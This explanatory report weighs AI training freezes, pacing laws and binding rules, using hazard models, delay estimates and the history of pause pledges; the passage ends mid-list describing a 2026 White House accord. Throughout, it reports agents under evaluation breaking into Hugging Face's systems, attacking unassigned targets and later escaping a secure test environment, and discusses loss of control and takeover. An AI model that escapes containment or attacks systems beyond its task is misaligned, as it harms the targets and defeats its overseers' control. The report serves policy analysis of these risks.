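# Training freezes and binding rules as ways to reduce AI risk

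## What are a training freeze and binding AI rules, and which risks are they for?

A training freeze is a halt on training AI models above a stated level, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Binding AI rules are laws that require the companies building such models to take steps such as testing them, guarding them against theft or reporting accidents, and that penalize companies that don't comply. People propose both because they fear that advanced AI could do serious and perhaps irreversible harm. Both mainly affect frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For several years, the demand to stop or slow down came mostly from outside these companies. In the summer of 2026, their own staff made a version of the same demand, followed by some of their chief executives.

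### How developers make a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units linked by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, developers begin by collecting and cleaning huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then prepare it for use by training it on worked examples of chosen tasks and by applying reinforcement learning,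 which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they connect the model to filters, web access and other software. A model that has tools and pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision is called an agent.

In the last stage, the company runs the finished model on its chips to answer customers' questions. This computation is called inference, and models that reason at length before answering need much more of it. Companies also use their models internally, where outsiders see little of them.

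All of this depends on compute, the chips and computing work behind AI. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", treats training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do and reports that the compute behind top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion over fourteen years. FLOP is a practical measure for a freeze because a developer can calculate the figure before a run starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

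The measure also has a weakness, because the big training run is a small part of what a developer does with its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million paid for the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of this spending. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but final runs were a minority of the spending at each. A freeze that covered only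 final runs would have left about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute spending available for finding better methods.

### The risks at issue

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which people use a capable model for cyberattacks, fraud or making weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. The risk depends largely on who can access a model and what its developer has done to protect it. A freeze on new training does nothing about models already in circulation, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

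*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that people have lost control of an AI system acting on its own when they can no longer count on being able to steer it, limit it or shut it down. The panel, a United Nations body of 40 experts, was writing about an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one its makers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel did not forecast a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

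The safety report of February 2026 reserved the term "loss of control" for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged the systems of the time incapable of that, but this was before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in doesn't meet the report's definition, because people did halt the agents, but it is hard to reconcile with the report's confidence in that judgement. It also happened before release, so a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would have come too late.

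Another risk is that developers may improve capabilities faster than anyone learns to make the results safe. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Slowing down addresses this risk most directly, because it gives safety researchers and regulators more time for each step in capability. But time alone may not be enough. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, but added that speed was not the only problem, because a safeguard designed today may fail once agents can understand it and plan around it.

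### What a measure restricts, and who imposes it

Proposals differ in what they restrict and who imposes them. A measure can restrict the pace of AI development or the way developers go about it. A company can adopt the measure itself, a legislature can make it law, or governments can agree on it by treaty. Four combinations recur in the debate.

| Case | What it restricts | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
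| Voluntary freeze | Pace, down to a halt | The company itself |
| Conduct rules | How developers test, secure, report on and release models | A legislature |
| Speed-limit law | Pace, short of a halt | A legislature |
| Treaty freeze | Pace, down to a halt | Several governments together |

A company can start a voluntary freeze without anyone's permission. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident forced his company to pause its model training. Nothing requires a company to start such a pause or prevents it from ending one early.

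Conduct rules do not limit how fast companies develop AI. Many of them make companies' existing promises legally binding. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks from stronger models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of that practice.

A speed-limit law is a newer idea. It is a form of what its advocates call pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as regulating when AIs above a specified capability level are created within a jurisdiction. The law might cap the share of a developer's compute that goes to making models more capable, or require a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next. A single country could also set the limit at zero by legislating a complete halt.

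One detailed draft of a treaty freeze, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that, so the cap is lower than the compute used to train models that were already publicly available. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under any compute cap. A full freeze therefore has to cover more than large training runs. Under the wider prohibition in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would also restrict research that raises general-purpose capabilities or helps developers spread training over many sites, and would monitor chips for forbidden work.

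Freezes and conduct rules overlap. A treaty freeze would need domestic laws to bind companies, and conduct rules can produce a freeze. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), favours making any developer that fails safety requirements stop frontier training until it can meet them. In 2023 the researcher David Manheim proposed nearly the reverse, a pause lasting only until governments had set up an agency to vet new frontier models, roughly as drug regulators vet medicines. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate in which Manheim took part, called this the "regulatory pause". The main difference is that a freeze stops training until somebody shows that it may resume, while most conduct rules let training continue until somebody finds a breach.

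In American politics, "moratorium" can also refer to two other kinds of measure. Some proposals would bar states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, which would halt state regulation but not training. Others would ban building data centers, usually because of concerns about local electricity, water and land. A building ban could slow AI by limiting compute, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, interviewed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), counted limits on power and water among the ways to promote a slowdown. But chips already installed would go on training models, and a developer can build elsewhere.

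### Calls to stop and calls to slow down

The modern debate dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The companies continued training. This first prominent call for a freeze was also a call for binding rules, because the signers asked for new regulators, audits, tracking of large pools of compute and liability for harm.

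When forecasters and activists who took AI risk seriously debated a pause later that year, the organisers could find nobody to argue for the plain six-month stop the letter had proposed, Astral Codex Ten reported. Developers would probably need that long to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving in the meantime, so capabilities might jump when training resumed, an effect known as overhang. Some participants preferred to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted a total stop because they expected advanced systems to deceive any regulator. Manheim concluded that the two camps differed much more in their predictions than in their values, with those who expected alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to go well opposing a pause.

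In October 2025 the same institute organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The institute later listed 134,015 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has no time limit and no FLOP threshold. The ban would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement targets a future kind of system, so it doesn't specify which of today's training runs, if any, would have to stop.

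The next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the AI industry on July 28, 2026. It had more than 1,200 signers on publication (Nolan, 2026) and later 1,386, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, thought this distinction allowed so many people to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the race, complained that the wording hid how many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. By one early count, the signers made up 9.8% of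 Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun, since about that summer, to speed up the building of its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He defined pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have, and said explicitly that it does not mean halting training. His plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, moves on to common standards and limits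 on pace among companies in democracies, and ends with agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. Among those agreements, he ranked a speed limit on self-improving AI as hard to reach and a full "pause" as the hardest.

Amodei also explained that in 2023 he saw little point in a pause because it was unclear how to use the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people very effectively, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that matter, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research, and some people in the 2023 debate had already made it. It is a weaker argument against the open letter, because building a regulator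 or an auditing profession did not require better models. Amodei now also counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

Amodei is also an interested party. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a handful of laboratories in one country write the rules under an exemption from antitrust law. By November Amodei was proposing legislation that included speed limits, but he still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He also wrote that it can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came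 to believe otherwise.

### Four tests

The choice among a voluntary freeze, conduct rules, a speed-limit law and a treaty freeze depends first on how much risk each would remove. That depends on which dangers it addresses, how people would use any time gained, and how much of the benefit would be lost if AI capabilities later jumped because of overhang, the compute that accumulates while training is restricted. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, so even a short freeze could end with far more compute available than when it began.

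Enforceability is a separate matter. Someone must be able to check compliance from outside (called verification here) and be willing and able to punish a breach.

A measure must also hold up if others continue the restricted work, openly or in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the standard objection, which is that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program. Similarly, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to honour a pause, and may fall behind those that don't. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to take part.

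Finally, testing and monitoring take money and time, and delay postpones whatever good the technology would have done. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some people who fear AI also see danger in going without it. Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. These are one writer's guesses, but they led him to favour short, carefully designed pauses over a long ban.

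## How much risk would a training freeze remove?

A training freeze reduces risk by delaying dangerous capabilities while safety research continues, so that developers know more about how to control the later models when they build them. How much risk it removes depends on how long the delay lasts and how much safety researchers learn during it. Both are hard to estimate, and the published numbers are based on a few people's guesses.

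### A model of delay and danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts the argument into an equation in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Much of AI research is software engineering, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, so models that can do it speed up the creation of their successors. Without restrictions, takeoff is assumed to last 18 months. The danger at any moment is

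λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e<sup>−S</sup>

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | The chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet |
| F | The capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end |
| dF/dt | How much capability rises per month |
| h(F) | The danger per month of having a model of capability F in use |
| k(F) | The danger per unit of capability gained, from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet |
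| S | The stock of safety knowledge |
| e<sup>−S</sup> | The fraction of the danger that remains despite that knowledge (e is about 2.718) |

A catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The danger from models in use builds up month by month, so a slower takeoff adds to it. The danger from each increase in capability depends only on the size of the increase, so slowing down doesn't directly change it. A complete halt sets dF/dt to zero and removes this second danger until training resumes. The benefit of a halt therefore has to come through S, from what safety researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a halt would leave the danger from later increases unchanged and add months of exposure to the models already in use.

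Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. Gan's example begins with a 75% chance of catastrophe, or an H of about 1.39. Safety research at its normal level adds 0.086 to S each month, or about 1.03 in a year. That multiplies all later danger by e<sup>−1.03</sup>, or about 0.36, and reduces H to 0.49. The models in use during the halt add roughly 0.02, which brings H to 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

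### Where the 75% and the 40% come from

The calculation assumes this apparently large benefit rather than deriving it. The 75% and the 40% both come from Lifland and colleagues, who offered them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Gan didn't base the learning rate, 0.086 a month, on an experiment, but chose it so that a year's halt would lower the 75% to 40%.

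The 40% was Lifland and colleagues' judgement about a hypothetical system, not a halt. In that system, outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government caps it, while the United States stays ahead of China. Treating this as a 12-month halt was a modelling choice, and Gan describes the results as a scenario rather than estimates.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about the learning rate, which is how quickly S grows in the equation, and therefore about how long a freeze would have to last. Amodei, as the previous section explained, believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

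The equation is more useful for comparing ways to use a freeze. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no compute of its own, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of a company's compute. That share is normally 5%. If a company gave all its compute to customers during a one-year freeze, safety learning would run at half speed and later danger would fall to about 0.60 of its previous level. If the company instead moved its capability research compute, which is half of the total, into safety research, later danger would fall to about 0.11. In the 75% example, the chance of catastrophe would be about 57% if the compute went to customers and about 15% if the capability research compute went to safety.

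The second result extrapolates the square-root rule far, since it implies eleven times the usual safety compute, and there may not be enough researchers or good ideas to use that much. But the gap is large enough that a freeze should specify how companies use the compute it frees. The simplest freeze that Lifland and colleagues describe would require companies to spend all of it on serving customers. That is relatively easy to check, but it may teach researchers less than any other version. They would like to add a minimum for safety research, but they expect regulators to have trouble telling it from capability research.

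### More safety research without a freeze

If the benefit of a freeze comes from safety knowledge, a company might get much of that benefit without stopping. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tests this with the same model. The company initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. It then moves compute from customers to safety research. Capability research keeps its share, so every new capability arrives on its original date. Over the whole takeoff, customers lose about as much service as they would receive in two average months.

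If the company raises safety's share of compute to about 15% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the company devotes more than a third of its compute to safety at the start and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. When the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Early safety work does more good because what researchers learn protects against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. Letting the company slow capability research as well lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point, and delays no capability by more than about half a month.

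This approach removes 24 percentage points of risk, compared with 35 for a year's halt in the same example. Neither figure is a forecast, because both depend on the same invented learning rate. The comparison is a little more reliable, since a lower rate would shrink both figures. It suggests that a large, early increase in safety research could provide much of what people hope to get from a freeze, though today's customers would be worse off.

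In the model, slowing capability research still reduces risk. When customers give up about 69% of their services during takeoff, extra safety research alone lowers the chance of catastrophe to 30%. Slowing capability research as well lowers it to 21%, with a delay of under three months. Gan also finds that once capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute, customers lose less if the extra compute for safety comes from capability research instead of from customers. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, paying customers made up no more than 27% of its compute spending. The remaining 73% includes free users and internal use, so capability research might be below the 64% threshold, but the accounts suggest that slowing it is the better option.

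In the model, a steady slowdown of capability research would raise the total risk if safety research were less than about 16% as productive as assumed, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh what researchers learned. The model also generously assumes that a regulator can see how the company divides its compute and enforce the division, and that safety research does not make models more capable, although in practice some of it does.

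### How much time the current proposals would gain

So far, "halt" has meant that capability stands still. A ban on large training runs would not stop capability from advancing, and the measures under discussion in late 2026 would do even less. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would try a 14-day waiting period before using each new model in its capability research. Amodei wants legislation to set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a research compute cap, which would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research.

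The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, Larsen and Dean, has made rough median estimates of how long each measure would delay various milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
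| 14-day waiting period | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | Explosive growth in AI capabilities | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

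These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland describes the figures for the longer waiting period as the middle of broad distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures depend on the wait continuing throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised it only as an experiment. Lifland also thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean call their one-year estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

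*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the same takeoff model, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. These figures are close to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because any error in the model affects both.

Under a different forecasting model, limits on compute could delay AI progress for much longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, and predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, task length rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts. If the relationship holds, a lasting limit on compute growth would slow AI progress a great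 deal. This prediction doesn't apply to a six-week delay to one training run, because the developer keeps all its chips.

### Why delaying one training run gains so little

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) reposted a passage in which Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei's reason was that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can matter a lot to Anthropic's competitive position but make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

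Other stages of development continue while pretraining is delayed. Helped by the company's AI agents, researchers still test new methods, prepare data and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. Final runs take up only a small part of research compute, as the previous section showed, and the chips set aside for the delayed run can do some of this other work. When the run begins six weeks later, it uses the better methods found in the meantime, and perhaps more chips, so the resulting model can be stronger than it would have been without the delay.

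Anthropic's main purpose was to gain time to improve the security of its model weights and the next model's alignment, rather than delay itself. If that work succeeds, the next model will be less dangerous whenever it appears. A freeze that ends when a developer meets a higher standard can therefore reduce risk by more than the delay alone would.

An industry-wide limit on pretraining would run into a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), that developers would not cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged a simple version good but weaker than other proposals. Developers could game the measure, and Pachocki acknowledged that it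 misses progress made outside pretraining.

A waiting period gains more because it slows the use of AI to improve AI. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still modest because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind the new one. The gap matters more once each new model greatly speeds up research. A compute cap acts sooner because it leaves researchers with fewer chips for experiments from the first day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum users elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately and the wait slows it for longer.

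According to Larsen and Dean, a 15% cap might gain a year, but even that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

### Overhang

Once a freeze ends, overhang can also reduce the time gained. Overhang includes the chips, data centers and more efficient training methods that accumulate during the freeze.

In 2023, opponents of a pause pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. They thought most of the danger from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability, when people have little time to notice a fault in one model before a much stronger one replaces it, so a pause that ended in such a jump could do more harm than good.

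Since then, the amount of compute has grown much faster than chip prices alone would explain. In Gan's model, a company's compute doubles every six months, about the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending grew from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Halving the share of compute a company gives to capability research would delay the end of takeoff by 7.5 months if its stock of chips stayed the same, but by only 4.1 months if the stock kept growing.

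The same arithmetic applies to a full halt. In the model, compute has diminishing returns, so a fourfold increase over a year only doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month halt, a company would resume at twice its old speed and finish takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. Takeoff would end only about five months later than without the halt, so safety researchers would have about five extra months by then rather than twelve, and the model puts most of the danger near the end. The fall from 75% to 40% leaves this effect out because it assumes a pause that also stops compute from growing.

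A company that could not use its new chips would eventually stop buying them. But developers commit to much of their compute years ahead, so a freeze of six or twelve months would probably end before construction slowed much. A freeze of several years would reduce investment more, although chip designs and training methods could still improve.

The timing of a slowdown matters too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a critical window, the range of capabilities in which models are useful for studying a danger but not yet dangerous enough to cause it. A six-month pause that ends before this window delays the window without lengthening it. If capabilities are still catching up from the pause when they reach the window, society may pass through it faster than it would have without the pause. The essay recommends starting to slow down before the window and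 continuing through it, with limits on compute that rise gradually and that governments can adjust as they learn more.

This is a good reply to the overhang objection, but it supports a long slowdown more than a freeze. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly regards halting AI and resuming later from a worse position as a blunder, and finds choosing the pace of development more promising. In 2023, opponents of a pause also doubted gradual exits. They expected political pressure to end a pause abruptly, and noted that even a careful exit would let training compute grow faster than it otherwise would have.

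### Safety research that needs stronger models

Another objection from 2023 was that a pause would make safety research worse. Engineers usually make systems safe by testing them, finding faults and correcting them, and a pause would have confined this work to models no stronger than GPT-4. Opponents compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose model to study and, in the opponents' view, produced theories that proved of little use. Much of the later progress came from work on large models, and some of it also made those models more capable. If safety and capability research are that hard to separate, a pause in capability research may also stop much safety research.

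The history is less relevant to a freeze that begins now. Researchers had no general-purpose models to study before 2020, but in a freeze starting in late 2026 they could study agents that have attacked real companies without being told to. The opponents also believed that GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as anyone could imagine, which would have left little to learn from it. After the Hugging Face break-in, that claim isn't plausible for the current models.

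The objection would become stronger again as a freeze went on, because researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from one generation of models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives this as a reason to let capabilities rise a little and then slow them again. Lifland and colleagues also value time late in takeoff more than early on, because the danger is greater then and smarter AI could help with safety research.

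Gan's results favour early safety work instead. The disagreement comes largely from the baseline model's assumption that AI makes capability research ten times as fast over the course of takeoff but does not speed up safety research at all. If safety research became more than about three times as productive, the advantage of doing it early could disappear. Whether to freeze now or wait for stronger models therefore depends a lot on how much AI will help safety researchers and whether anyone can trust its help by then.

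### Postponed benefits and existing harms

A delay that gives safety researchers more time also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei expects great advances in medicine, science and poverty reduction, which is one reason he calls a pause undesirable. In Gan's model, slower capability research hurts customers because better models reach them later and research uses chips for longer before releasing them at the end of takeoff.

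The usual reply is that a delay postpones the benefits, whereas a catastrophe would destroy them permanently. Suppose that safe AI would bring equal benefits every year for the next 50 years, and that the chance of catastrophe is 25%. A one-year delay would lose a fiftieth of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least about 1.5 percentage points. But someone who thinks the chance is only 1% would reject the same delay, since even removing all of the risk would not make up for the lost year. Much of the disagreement about postponed benefits therefore comes from disagreement about how large the risk is.

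That calculation also treats the benefits as interchangeable, but a person who dies during the delay gains nothing from a cure that arrives the following year. A short freeze could justify this loss if it greatly reduced risk. The case is weaker for a measure such as the six-week delay if it only postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although it would then barely delay the benefits either.

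The danger from models already in use, h(F) in the equation, continues every month during a freeze. Gan assumes this danger is small at the start of takeoff and places three quarters of the total danger in the second half of the capability scale. Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks or fraud with today's models would put more of the danger at the start and expect a freeze to remove less risk.

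A freeze could increase the use of existing models, because companies could shift compute from research to serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. More people could then use the models, for good and bad purposes. The share for systems that watch for misuse rises from 4% to 11%, which might offset some of the added danger. Holding capability at one level also gives thieves more time to steal a model's weights and other developers more time to catch up. A freeze alone would not address these problems, so a government would still need rules on security and misuse for the models already in service.

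## What happened when scientists and companies were asked to stop?

A freeze gains time only if the people doing the work stop. AI developers have faced requests to stop since 2023. Biologists, nuclear powers and whaling nations faced similar requests earlier, with mixed results.

### The six months after the 2023 letter

The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4. The pause was to cover all the key developers, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

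No major developer announced a pause. In May 2023, Google said it was still training its next model, Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest version took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, so Google was training the kind of model the signers had asked laboratories not to train. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, but neither release went against the request because neither model was clearly stronger than GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

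OpenAI's behaviour is harder to classify. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, though he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. In November he told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. The company never agreed to the six-month limit but may have kept to it because it wasn't ready for its next big run, and outsiders could not tell whether it was deliberately holding back.

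The letter may have had more effect on politics, although the popularity of ChatGPT was already pushing governments in the same direction. On July 21, 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect their weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content, but none promised to limit training.

### Anthropic's pledge and its later delay

Anthropic came closest to promising a freeze. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set required safety and security measures for each level of capability. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

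In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company could do this because it had written the policy itself, and no regulator or court had a say. This is a serious weakness of any such pledge, because the pressure to drop it is greatest when rivals are close behind and keeping it would harm the company most.

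Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. In his November 30 essay, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining and the 14-day waiting period, which together postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. He also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The hold keeps new models away from criminals, but Anthropic can still use them internally, and only the 14-day waiting period limits their use in building better models.

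*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related work. This may matter more than the delay's dates, since a delay reduces risk mainly through what safety researchers learn during it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

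Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce these steps. The company decides whether it has met its higher standard. The outside evaluators who now work inside it could report a broken promise, but they cannot stop a training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post asked whether anyone could distinguish the delay from a normal cycle, in which a developer finishes pretraining one group of models and then spends months refining them. Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but it depends on an employee being willing to risk their job.

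Other critics accept that the delay is real but think it is far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. Delaying each by 14 days would gain 84 days in total, even if nothing else advanced in the meantime. He noted that Amodei wants a longer wait written into law but won't adopt it alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised the strategy behind the steps. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its rivals in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz thinks even the best of these practices are inadequate, and that Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence by competing for the lead.

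Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which supporters shorten to SURA. A commenter on the forum post gave the main argument against it. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance from 80% to 60%. The argument assumes that a stop would not change anyone else's behaviour. Stopping alone would be worthwhile if it had a better than 57% chance of bringing about a general slowdown in which AI had a 95% chance of going well. Every company that trusts itself more than its rivals could also use the same argument to justify continuing.

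OpenAI has paused too, but after accidents. Its first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and in late September Fortune reported a second, after the company's agents had again escaped a secure test environment. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop when it has an urgent reason, but not that it would stop because of a danger that was only predicted.

### The White House accord

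On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
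- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
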